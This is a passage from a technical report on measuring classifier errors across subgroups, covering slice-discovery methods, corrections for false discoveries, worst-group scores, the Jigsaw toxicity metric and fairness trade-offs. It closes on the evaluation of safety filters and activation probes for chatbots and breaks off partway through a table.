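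In algorithmic measurement, a program groups the items and compares the groups' error rates, and a person then works out what the items in a high-error group have in common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried k-means, which sorts items into k clusters around central points, on the network's internal representation of each X-ray. In the pneumothorax data, 17 per cent of the cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84 per cent in the low-error cluster. But in the limb X-rays, the two clusters had similar shares of surgical hardware (29 and 26 per cent) and joint disease (12 and 8 per cent), although the network did far worse on joint disease. A program can miss a large failure if the representation doesn't separate the failing group from the rest.

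### Searching combinations of recorded features

Some programs search features that the data already contain, such as the language of a request or the age of an account. Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, introduced, looks for "slices", groups of items that share one or more recorded values. Its main version works as follows:

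1. Divide numeric features into ranges, so that every feature has a limited set of values.
2. For each single value, compare the average loss inside the slice with the average loss outside it.
3. Keep the slice as a candidate if the effect size, √2 × (loss inside − loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside), reaches a chosen minimum.
4. Test whether chance could explain the difference, using Welch's t-test, which allows for groups of unequal size and variance. Report the slices that pass.
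5. Add one more condition to each slice that did not qualify, and repeat until there are enough results.

Chung and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The largest problem slice was married people, who made up 14,065 of the roughly 30,000 people in the data, with an effect size of 0.58. An alternative version, which trains a decision tree to separate errors from correct answers, also returned groups of five and seven people defined by long chains of conditions. A tree divides the data into groups that don't overlap, so it can miss one of two overlapping problems. When the researchers planted problem slices by randomly flipping labels, the main version recovered them more accurately than the tree, and clustering did much worse than either.

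Step 5 leaves a gap, because the program never looks inside a slice it has already reported. In the face-analysis results for IBM, "women" and "darker-skinned people" might both qualify, and Slice Finder would then not examine darker-skinned women, who had the highest error rate. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that this rule can hide the most interesting slices. Their program instead gives every slice a score and returns the highest:

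Score = α × (average error in slice / average error overall − 1) − (1 − α) × (all items / items in slice − 1)

The weight α sets how much a high error rate counts relative to size. Adding a condition never increases a slice's size or total error, so SliceLine can calculate an upper limit on the scores of all narrower slices and skip those that cannot reach the top of the list. This made an exact search feasible on advertising data with 192 million rows, where SliceLine examined slices with up to six conditions in less than 45 minutes.

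The size term affects whether SliceLine would report filter A's failure. Among the 1,000 harmful requests, the 50 prescription forgeries have an error rate of 0.90, about 14 times the average of 0.064. With α at 0.95, which Sagadeeva and Boehm used in most of their experiments, this slice scores 11.5. With α at 0.5, it scores −3.0, and SliceLine reports only slices with positive scores. The default minimum size is 32 items or 1 per cent of the data, whichever is larger. If the evaluator ran the search on all 10,000 requests, the minimum would be 100, so SliceLine would exclude a slice of 50.

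### Why checking one feature at a time is not enough

Suppose an evaluator has recorded the language and length of 1,000 harmful requests, with 250 in each combination. The table shows a filter's recall.

| | Short | Long | Both lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Other languages | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| All languages | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A report by language or by length would show 0.8 for both groups, yet the filter misses 40 per cent of long English requests and 40 per cent of short requests in other languages.

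Slice Finder's main version would find these groups because no single feature shows a difference, so the search continues to pairs. With α at 0.95, SliceLine would score each failing pair 0.80 and each single feature value −0.05. A decision tree might miss the groups because it chooses one split at a time and neither feature separates the errors on its own.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, use the same pattern to criticize fairness tests. Their imaginary classifier gives a positive result only to black men and white women. Half of each sex and half of each race get a positive result, so the classifier passes a test on sex or race alone, but no black woman or white man gets that result. They found similar but less extreme violations when they applied standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026)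 describes later experiments in which common methods for making classifiers fairer often passed the test on single attributes but failed it on combinations.

Checking every combination of features soon becomes impractical, because twenty yes-or-no features define about a million groups, most of which would be empty in a test of 1,000 requests. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the group with the largest fairness violation is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple kinds of group. They also show that ordinary learning algorithms can often find it, and they use these algorithms to audit classifiers on a crime data set with 18 protected attributes.

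### Clustering by representation, label and prediction

Images and free text may have few recorded features, or none that matter. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) developed Domino, a method that works in three steps directly from the images or text.

1. **Embed.** A separate model turns each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar items have similar numbers. Domino uses models such as CLIP, which place images and text descriptions in the same space.
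2. **Slice.** A mixture model, which assumes that the data come from several overlapping groups, assigns items to groups by embedding, true label and prediction.
3. **Describe.** The program averages the embeddings in each group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding matches the result best.

In the second step, the model chooses groups that make the observed data as likely as possible. The likelihood of one item is

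Σ share of group × P(embedding | group) × [P(true label | group) × P(prediction | group)]^γ

where the sum runs over all groups. With γ at 0, Domino groups items only by similarity. A larger γ favours groups whose items also have the same label and prediction, such as harmful requests that a filter passed.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of data set and model, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, they already knew of at least one group on which the model did badly. Domino identified the known group in 36 per cent of cases, compared with at most 23 per cent for earlier methods. Because it missed the group in almost two-thirds of cases, an evaluator who runs it and finds nothing has little reason to conclude that no group is failing. The researchers warn that such tools could give users "a false sense of security".

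For trained models classifying photographs, embeddings from outside models picked out the known groups considerably better than the classifier's own internal representation, which earlier methods had used. The gap was much smaller when the failure came from a misleading clue like the chest drain, probably because a classifier that relies on a clue also represents it internally. For that kind of failure in photographs, sorting the items into the four cells of the confusion matrix worked better than Domino's mixture model.

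### A test on medical images

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares Domino with the usual practice of reporting results by recorded features such as age and sex. Bissoto and colleagues removed the true labels from Domino's clustering, leaving only embeddings and predictions, and set the number of groups to 15. They fitted the groups on validation images and measured accuracy on separate test images.

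| | CheXpert-Plus | SLICE-3D |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions |
| Task | Detect an enlarged heart | Tell malignant from benign |
| Training images | 178,684 | 252,047 |
| Validation images | 22,263 | 80,516 |
| Test images | 22,281 | 68,496 |
| Lowest accuracy in a discovered group | Below 60% | 5% |

The researchers first tested Domino on a case where they already knew the cause of the errors. They added two marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and made both more common among the positive cases. They treated the lines as a recorded feature and the tag as a hidden one. Comparing results with and without the lines missed the larger performance gap, which the tag caused, but the groups Domino found revealed it.

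On the unaltered chest X-rays, accuracy was about 90 per cent in most discovered groups but below 60 per cent in some. Grouping the X-rays by any of the 20 recorded attributes, which included age, sex and other illnesses, did not reveal a group with accuracy that low. The discovered groups also did not match these attributes well, so the causes may be something nobody recorded. On the skin images, the discovered groups matched visible features such as lesion size and colour, but grouping the images by those features alone did not show the same gaps in performance.

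The comparison probably favours Domino, because its groups depend partly on the classifier's predictions. At a prevalence of 0.01, filter A has an accuracy of 0.98, but its accuracy among the requests it flags equals its precision, which is 0.32. A group made up of all flagged requests would be 66 percentage points below overall accuracy even if those requests had nothing else in common. The skin-lesion group with 5 per cent accuracy contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so the network must have called at least about 680 of the benign ones malignant. Domino may largely have gathered false alarms, though the match with visible features suggests that the groups also share something else. Splitting the recorded groups by prediction as well would have made the comparison fairer.

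### Do the discovered groups mean anything to people?

A developer who learns only that cluster 12 has low accuracy doesn't know what data to collect or what to fix. *GH-ESD* (2025) criticizes existing methods because their groups are often regions of an embedding space that don't match any concept people recognize. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) tested this by examining the descriptions that several methods produced, inspecting sample images and comparing the groups with known ones. The methods found groups with much higher error rates, but their descriptions were not enough for a user to act on.

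Researchers have also tried to measure coherence automatically. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) proposes a measure of how tightly a group's items lie together. The measure ranked four methods in much the same order as a comparison with labelled groups did. It is useful when there are no labels, but it only shows that the items are similar, and a person still has to work out what they have in common.

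In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations from an outside language model may be wrong about why the classifier failed. They use classifiers that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as "dark skin", and then predict the class from those concepts. Changing one concept at a time shows which concepts drive the errors. In their tests, this recovered known biases better than earlier methods. But it requires a classifier built this way, and the explanations can only use concepts on the classifier's list. They also found that some groups were only noise, so they rank groups by a composite of coherence and consistency that gives very small groups less weight. A rare but serious failure could therefore rank low.

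Most of this evidence concerns images. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that researchers have tried embedding-based methods on only a few narrow language tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. The results may therefore not carry over to a filter that reads requests.

### Searching many groups finds bad ones by chance

The risk that some group looks weak by chance grows quickly with the number of groups. If a filter misses 6.4 per cent of every kind of harmful request, a given group of 50 requests has about a 1.3 per cent chance of eight or more misses. With 100 separate groups of that size, the chance that at least one has that many misses is 74 per cent.

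Kearns and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, someone could define a group as all the items the classifier got wrong. The classifier's accuracy on that group is zero by definition, and the group provides no information about future items.

One protection is to make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 100 groups and a level of 0.05, each group needs a p-value below 0.0005. The group with eight misses would fail this test, while filter A's result on prescription forgeries would easily pass. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It aims to keep the average share of false findings among the reported groups at or below a chosen level q. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most k × q / m, and reports the groups with the k smallest p-values.

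Both corrections require the number of tests in advance, which is awkward for a search that keeps adding conditions. Slice Finder therefore uses alpha-investing, which starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses some of it on each test and adds to it after each discovery.

A second protection is to look for groups in one part of the data and check them in another. In the example with 100 groups, a falsely suspected group has only a 1.3 per cent chance of having eight or more misses again in 50 new requests. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, combine this with a test based on shuffled data, in a procedure they call JANUS. It takes a fixed list of yes-or-no features and calculates the difference in error rate between items with and without each feature. It then makes "decoys" by shuffling the yes-or-no values among the items, which removes any real link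 to the errors, and estimates

Share of false findings = (number of features / number of decoys) × decoys above the threshold / features above the threshold

If five of 41 features and one of 100 decoys exceed the threshold, the estimate is 0.41/5, or 0.08. JANUS picks the lowest threshold at which the estimate is at most 0.10. It confirms a feature only if the difference in the second part of the data has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

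Repantis and colleagues used JANUS on the answers of Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model. On their own 160-question test, the model got 65 per cent of questions wrong when the answer took a long chain of table lookups and 7.5 per cent wrong otherwise. JANUS confirmed this difference, but it confirmed no failing subgroup on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. They then ran simulations with the same numbers of items and features.

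| | Own test | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items for discovery / confirmation | 80 / 80 | 75 / 75 | 55 / 60 |
| Features tested | 10 | 7 | 41 |
| Chance of confirming a false pattern, JANUS | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Chance of confirming a false pattern, Benjamini-Hochberg | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Chance that JANUS confirms a real gap of 10 points | 3.3% | 3.7% | 1.5% |

The decoys offered no advantage over Benjamini-Hochberg, which gave fewer false alarms with the same confirmation step. More importantly, tests this small nearly always miss a real gap of 10 points. A gap would have to be about 36 or 37 points in the first two settings, and 46 or 47 in the third, to have an 80 per cent chance of being confirmed. The lack of confirmed patterns on the benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the model's errors are evenly spread.

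SliceLine found groups with high error rates in both benchmarks. It searched a different list of candidate groups from JANUS, so the JANUS result doesn't prove that those groups were false. Sagadeeva and Boehm considered false discoveries unlikely because of the minimum group size, the short list of results and manual checks. But these safeguards don't replace a test on new data when a benchmark sample has only 115 or 150 questions.

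A minimum group size also limits false discoveries. *AutoSlicer* (2022) uses both a minimum size and a p-value threshold in its search. The minimum also saves time, because the program can skip all subgroups of a group that is too small, but it excludes rare groups whose failures are real. An evaluator can instead treat a small, suspicious group as a lead, write down what its items seem to share, and collect new items that fit the description.

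### What stays out of reach

No search can measure errors on a group that is absent from the test data. If filter A's test contained no requests in Swahili, there would be no Swahili misses for an auditor to read and no Swahili items for Slice Finder or Domino to group. Experts completing a schema could still ask for Swahili examples if they thought of the language. Sagadeeva and Boehm mention related research on searching databases for combinations of recorded feature values with too few items. Such a search could show that the test has no long requests in Swahili, provided that someone recorded language and length and included Swahili among the possible values.

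## Can a single score be built that exposes the worst failures?

Once an evaluator has labelled the groups, a composite can include the recall on each group. Filter A's recall is 0.98 on the common kind of harmful request and 0.10 on the rare kind, so its plain mean is 0.54. Filter B's recall is 0.92 on the common kind and 0.90 on the rare kind, so its mean is 0.91. The plain mean ranks filter B first here only because the rare kind counts for half of it. If the evaluator splits the 950 common requests into nineteen kinds of 50, with the same recall in each, the means equal the overall recalls, 0.936 for filter A and 0.919 for filter B, and filter A ranks first again.

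### Four designs

The simplest remedy is the worst-group score, the lowest value that any group has:

Worst-group score = minimum of m(g) over all groups g

where m(g) is the measure in group g, here recall. All the values are on the same measure, so this avoids the problem of comparing recall with something as different as the AUC.

A power mean allows the other groups some influence:

M(p) = [(1/N) × Σ m(g)^p]^(1/p)

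N is the number of groups. An exponent of 1 gives the plain mean and −1 the harmonic mean. The more negative the exponent, the closer the result is to the minimum.

Conditional value at risk averages over the worst fraction of cases. Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, applies it to groups and counts a group in part if only part of it fits into that fraction. For recall and a worst fraction β, the formula is

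Worst-fraction average = (1/β) × Σ (part of β that falls in group g) × m(g)

with the groups taken from the worst upwards. For filter A and β = 0.10, the rare kind fills half of the worst tenth of harmful requests and the common kind fills the other half, which gives 0.54. If β is no larger than the worst group's share, the result is simply the minimum, as in Mansouri's test with four equally weighted groups and a β of 0.05.

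The last design is a pass mark. The classifier passes only if m(g) is at least r(g) in every group, where r(g) is the level required for that group.

| | Filter A, two groups | Filter B, two groups | Filter A, twenty groups | Filter B, twenty groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.936 | 0.919 |
| Worst-group score | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Power mean, exponent −5 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
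| Average over the worst 10% of harmful requests | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Pass mark of 0.80 in every group | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |

All four designs rank filter B first, however the evaluator divides the common kind. The worst-fraction average does so only while β is below about 0.72, because at β = 1 it equals overall recall, which is higher for filter A. It also has to be computed over groups, not individual requests. If the evaluator takes the worst 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests individually, they include all 64 of filter A's misses and all 81 of filter B's, so the averages are 0.36 and 0.19 and filter A ranks first. When each outcome is either a catch or a miss, the worst individual cases contain no more information than the total number of misses.

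A filter that flags everything has perfect recall in every group, so any of these scores needs to be paired with a limit on false alarms. Filters A and B have the same number of false alarms, so recall alone is enough to compare them.

### Severity weights

The minimum depends on which group does worst, whether or not failures there do much harm. Severity weights address harm directly. If a rare miss is w times as bad as a common one, then

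Weighted recall = 1 − (common misses + w × rare misses) / (950 + 50w)

Filter A has 19 common and 45 rare misses, and filter B has 76 and 5, so the two tie on weighted recall when w is about 1.43, as they did on expected cost. At w = 10, weighted recall is 0.68 for filter A and 0.91 for filter B.

Ranking these two filters by the minimum therefore amounts to assuming that w is above 1.43, which is plausible for forged prescriptions compared with harassment. But the minimum can also imply much less plausible values of w. A third filter that caught 12 per cent of both kinds would have a worst-group score of 0.12, beating filter A's 0.10, even though it would catch only one more rare request than A and miss 817 more of the common ones. The power mean with exponent −5 would also rank the third filter higher, at 0.12 against 0.115. A pass mark of 0.80 would reject both filters, which is more useful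 than ranking one above the other.

### The Jigsaw score

The best-known attempt to build such a score comes from a 2019 competition that Google's Jigsaw unit ran on the data science site Kaggle. Entrants built models to detect toxic comments, meaning rude or disrespectful ones that might drive someone out of a discussion. Earlier models had learned to associate the names of frequently attacked groups with toxicity, so they gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments that mentioned gay people or Muslims.

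Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, released the 1.8 million comments behind the competition. About 8 per cent were toxic overall, against 28 per cent of those that mentioned homosexuality. For each identity, they calculate three AUCs:

- The subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that mention the identity. A low value means the model can't tell them apart.
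- The BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic comments that don't mention the identity with harmless ones that do. A low value points to false positives for the identity.
- The BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares harmless comments that don't mention the identity with toxic ones that do. A low value points to missed abuse.

The last two closely resemble the cross-group AUC that Kallus and Zhou applied to reoffending scores. On simple test sentences containing the word "homosexual", the first version of Jigsaw's own toxicity model had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BNSP AUC of 1.0, but its BPSN AUC was 0.43, meaning it ranked harmless sentences with that word above toxic sentences without it more often than not. A later version, trained with extra harmless examples, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91.

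Borkan and colleagues advised against reducing these results to one number, because single metrics "are likely to obfuscate essential information". A competition needs a ranking, though, and according to *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias in Toxic* (2019), the organizers introduced a power mean for the purpose. *Determination of toxic comments and unintended model bias minimization using Deep learning* (2023) writes the whole score with adjustable weights. The values appear in *mlebench/competitions/jigsaw-unintended-bias-in-toxicity-classification/grade.py*, a program that re-creates the competition's scoring for a benchmark of AI agents. With nine identities and an exponent of −5, the score is

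Score = 0.25 × overall AUC + 0.25 × M(subgroup AUCs) + 0.25 × M(BPSN AUCs) + 0.25 × M(BNSP AUCs)

The program rounds every prediction to 0 or 1 before it calculates an AUC. The resulting AUC equals balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, so this version depends on a threshold, which AUCs were chosen to avoid. According to slides from Data Council, which runs data conferences, more than 3,000 teams took part and the winners used BERT, a language model.

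The power mean exposes a low score on one identity better than a plain mean would. If eight identities have a BPSN AUC of 1 and the ninth has 0.5, the plain mean is 0.94 and the power mean is 0.74. But the outer formula is an ordinary average, so high scores on the other measures can again offset much of the low one. If the same model has an overall AUC of 0.99 and perfect values on the other two AUCs, its final score is 0.933. A model with 0.92 on every measure and every identity scores 0.92 and ranks lower, even though the first model can't distinguish harmless comments about one identity from abuse aimed elsewhere.

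*HateXplain* (2020), a hate speech benchmark that covers ten communities, uses the same power means but reports the three means separately, so readers can still see the direction of the error.

Some faults barely affect any of the three AUCs. For example, a model may score every harmless comment about an identity above other harmless comments but below toxic ones. Borkan and colleagues measure this shift with two further metrics, the average equality gaps, which the competition score left out. On sentences with the word "bisexual", the BPSN AUC improved from 0.97 to 0.99 between the two versions of the toxicity model, while the gap for harmless sentences grew from 0.35 to 0.41. This means that a harmless sentence with that word scored above a harmless background sentence in 91 per cent of pairs, up from 85 per cent. A moderator using a low threshold would see harmless comments with the word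 flagged more often than other harmless comments.

The nine identities also exclude transgender people, although raters had labelled 2,499 comments as mentioning them, and 21 per cent of those comments were toxic. The score has no term for combinations of identities, such as Black women, or for the length of a comment. Length mattered because the first version was more biased on short comments, and retraining improved results on those but changed little over all comments.

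### Worst-group accuracy as a standard

Machine learning researchers have adopted the lowest accuracy across groups as a goal, which they call worst-group accuracy. For an early and influential study, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a data set called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can do well on average by using the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

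A network trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 97.3 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and blond men are rare, the figures were 94.8 and 41.1. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all items. The alternative, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimizes the loss of the worst group:

Choose the model with the lowest value of max over g of (average loss in group g)

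At first this hardly helped. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1 per cent, because a large network can fit every training image perfectly, including the rare ones, which leaves no loss to reduce in any group. The errors appeared only on new images. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, so that the network could no longer memorize the data, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 88.3 per cent on CelebA. Ordinary training with early stopping reached 6.7 and 25.0 per cent.

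These groups combine the true class with the background or the person's sex, so the lowest group accuracy reflects errors on both classes. A model that calls everything a waterbird has zero accuracy on landbirds. Unlike worst-group recall, worst-group accuracy therefore penalizes a filter that flags everything.

Worst-group accuracy is still the standard measure. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses it as the primary metric on most of its data sets and also reports average accuracy. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve methods. The table shows four of them, with worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second, in per cent. CivilComments is a version of the toxicity data with sixteen groups, each combining one of eight identities with one of the two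 classes.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6 / 97.3 | 47.7 / 94.9 | 58.6 / 92.1 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 / 92.7 | 89.3 / 92.6 | 69.0 / 89.9 |
| LEIA | 90.7 / 93.3 | 85.0 / 95.2 | 72.9 / 90.9 |
| POTER, the researchers' own method | 90.9 / 92.7 | 90.4 / 91.2 | 71.0 / 89.9 |

The gains over ordinary training are large, and someone who looked only at average accuracy would have rejected most of them. On Waterbirds, the newer methods barely improve on group DRO, but they need group labels only for a small validation set, whereas group DRO needs them for every training item.

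Wrong labels undo much of this progress. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of the training labels at random, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6 to 52.2 per cent. Mislabelled items tend to have a high loss, so a method that gives more weight to high losses also gives more weight to labelling errors. The worst-group accuracy of POTER, which weights training items by their similarity to a clean reference set, fell only to 85.3 per cent.

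### Small groups distort the minimum

As described earlier, a group can look weak by chance, so the lowest measured score tends to fall below the true minimum. If a filter has a true recall of 0.90 in each of twenty groups of 50 requests, its lowest measured recall will be about 0.815 on average. With the same 1,000 requests split into two groups of 500, it will be about 0.89. An evaluator who checks more groups will therefore tend to report a lower score for the same filter, which discourages checking more groups. Pass marks applied to every group have the same problem. With twenty groups of 50, this filter has a 17 per cent chance of falling below a pass mark of 0.80 in at least one group.

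Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this problem in every common summary of differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst group. All of them exaggerate the true differences, usually more so when groups are small. For the variance, the size of the exaggeration is known:

Expected observed variance = true variance between groups + average sampling variance

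In the example, the sampling variance is 0.90 × 0.10/50 = 0.0018, so the measured recalls will have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points even if the true recalls are all equal. Subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance from the variance of the measured recalls corrects for this.

Bootstrapping, a common way to get a confidence interval by resampling the data, adds a second source of noise that also needs subtracting. In simulations where all groups performed equally well, ordinary 95 per cent bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero. Intervals with both corrections contained it more than 99 per cent of the time. When Lum and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts income, differences in recall by age and race that had seemed clear were no longer distinguishable from zero. That doesn't show that the groups were equal, since the smallest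 age group made up 0.1 per cent of the test data.

A very small group can also determine how methods rank. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists a Waterbirds validation set (the data used to choose settings) whose smallest group has 13 images. One image changes that group's accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, far more than the difference between the better methods in the table. If a model gets 12 of the 13 right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy on that group is 0.67 to 0.99.

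### Confidence bounds and shrinkage

One option is to score each group by the lower end of its confidence interval. Filter B's interval for the rare kind starts at 0.79, so it would narrowly miss a threshold of 0.80. If there were twenty groups and the evaluator wanted 95 per cent confidence that all the bounds held together, the Bonferroni correction would lower this one to about 0.70. The lowest of these bounds is below the lowest observed recall, so using it doesn't remove the downward bias, but it does support the claim that true recall is probably at least this high in every group. Mansouri calculates a worst-fraction average from simultaneous bounds in the same way, and warns that a low bound on its own doesn't show that the true value is low.

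Three verdicts are therefore better than a simple pass or fail. A group passes if its whole interval lies above the mark and fails if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval includes the mark, the test has too few cases to decide. With a mark of 0.80, filter A clearly fails on the rare kind, where its interval is 0.04 to 0.21, while filter B needs to be tested on more requests.

Sagawa and colleagues use a related idea in training. They add C/√n to the loss of a group with n items, where C is a constant they tune. This gives small groups extra weight, because a network's accuracy on them drops most between training and new data. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy dropped by 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest.

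Shrinkage works in the opposite direction. It pulls each group's measured recall towards the overall figure, and it pulls harder when the group is small:

Shrunk recall = k × measured recall + (1 − k) × overall recall

k = true variance between groups / (true variance between groups + sampling variance)

In the example with twenty equal groups, the true variance is zero, so every group's estimate moves to the overall recall and the false alarm disappears. Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide rare disasters. If an evaluator assumes that groups typically differ by about 5 percentage points, filter A's recall of 0.10 on 50 rare requests becomes 0.37. If the test had contained only five such requests and filter A had missed them all, the shrunk estimate would be 0.77, which looks tolerable. Shrinkage works well for estimating recall across many ordinary groups,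 but the lower bound is better for deciding whether a filter is safe.

### Worse results elsewhere, and groups nobody listed

Developers can raise the worst-group score while making other groups worse. Suppose they retrain filter A until it catches 90 per cent of each kind of harmful request. Its worst-group score rises from 0.10 to 0.90, the same as filter B's, but it now misses 100 harmful requests instead of 64, while filter B misses 81. A score based on the gap between groups would be even more misleading, because it would rank the retrained filter, which has no gap, above filter B. It would also rank a filter that caught nothing above filter B. Lum and colleagues add that an exaggerated gap can lead developers to retrain a model that didn't need it, harming every group.

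The results from Jo and colleagues show that improving the worst group can lower average accuracy, but does not have to. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by more than four points under POTER, so some of the larger groups must have become worse. On CelebA, LEIA raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7 to 85.0 per cent with no loss in average accuracy. A pass mark handles this trade-off well if it is applied first and the classifiers that pass are then compared on the cost of their misses. With a mark of 0.85 on measured recall, both filter B and the retrained filter A pass. Filter B then comes out ahead because the two miss equally many rare requests and filter B misses fewer common ones.

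The harder objection to using a minimum is that it covers only the listed groups. The Waterbirds dataset has a group for waterbirds on land because its designers already knew that networks rely on backgrounds. In Mansouri's experiment, networks trained in the ordinary way correctly classified 92.0 per cent of waterbirds over water. When he pasted the same birds onto other water backgrounds, accuracy was 93.2 per cent, but on land backgrounds it was 40.6 per cent. A test that showed waterbirds only over water would have given them a high score and missed the failure on land. Searches for unlabelled groups can lengthen the list, but Jo and colleagues still describe groups entirely absent from the validation data as an open challenge.

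### Calibration and equal error rates conflict

An evaluator might want a stricter score, one that is perfect only if the classifier treats all groups alike in every respect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a classifier usually cannot meet three such conditions at once: its scores are calibrated within each group, the actual positives have the same average score in each group, and so do the actual negatives. The last two conditions generalize equal miss rates and equal false-positive rates.

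The reason is short enough to give in full. If the scores in a group are calibrated, their average equals the group's prevalence. Let y be the average score of the positives and x that of the negatives. Then

prevalence = prevalence × y + (1 − prevalence) × x

which rearranges to

prevalence / (1 − prevalence) = x / (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is the same, so the prevalence must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where y = 1 and x = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version: a classifier can come close to all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the prevalences are close to equal. The result applies to both human judges and algorithms.

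In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Chouldechova proved a similar limit for yes-or-no decisions. It follows from the formula for precision, rearranged:

False-positive rate = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

Suppose 10 per cent of requests in one language are harmful and 30 per cent in another, and a filter has a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.80 in both. Its false-positive rate is then 2.5 per cent in the first language and 9.6 per cent in the second, so a harmless request in the second language is almost four times as likely to be blocked. Retraining cannot change this ratio while precision and recall are equal across the two languages and prevalence differs.

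The conflict arises between groups that contain both harmful and harmless requests, such as languages. It doesn't arise between the common and rare kinds in filter A's test, which contain only harmful requests. The proofs rule out equality but still allow good results in every group. The filter in the example would meet a minimum recall of 0.85 and a false-positive limit of 10 per cent in both languages. An operator who also wants equal false-positive rates can raise the threshold for the second language, but must then accept a different recall or precision there. If a composite averaged the gaps between languages in all three measures, its weights would determine which differences were accepted.

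## What do reported scores show about classifiers used to keep AI systems safe?

Companies that offer chatbots run classifiers alongside the language model to catch dangerous requests and replies. Most of these classifiers read text. An input filter checks the user's message, and an output filter checks the model's reply before the user sees it. The guard models in the first section are filters of this kind.

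An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations instead of the text of a conversation. Activations are numbers the model computes for every token (a word or part of a word) as it processes the conversation. The model has to compute them anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that their probes need about a millionth of the computation of a separate language model that reads the same conversation.

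### What a miss and a false alarm cost

A false alarm denies someone an answer to a harmless question if the filter blocks whatever it flags, but it only uses some computing time if the flag sends the conversation to a second, more compute-intensive classifier. McKenzie and colleagues therefore think that a false-positive rate of 20 to 40 per cent could be acceptable for a probe used as a first stage, though not for one that acts on users directly. Their probes flag "high-stakes" conversations, meaning those whose text suggests that significant harm could follow. Many of these are legitimate, such as requests for medical advice, so blocking them all would make little sense.

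The harm from a miss depends on what comes after the classifier. If an input filter misses a harmful request, the model may still refuse it or an output filter may stop the reply, but a harmful reply that gets past the last output filter reaches the user.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) evaluate probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They use a weighted error rate, with weights that reflect how serious they consider each kind of error. False alarms on ordinary traffic get a weight of 50, missed attacks get 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, which are hard to tell from attacks, get 2.

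These weights apply to rates, so how much a single error counts depends on how common attacks are. If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, a miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic. If 1 in a million is, a miss counts as much as 100,000. Readers therefore also need an estimate of prevalence to judge whether the weights are reasonable.

### What four evaluations report

Two further evaluations cover text filters. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built a guard model for 17 languages and compared it with eight other filters. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) measured how often three guard models flag sentences that mention particular groups of people. The table shows how each of the four evaluations reports its results.

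| | Headline measure | False-positive rate at which recall is given | By language | By kind of harm | By length | By source of data |
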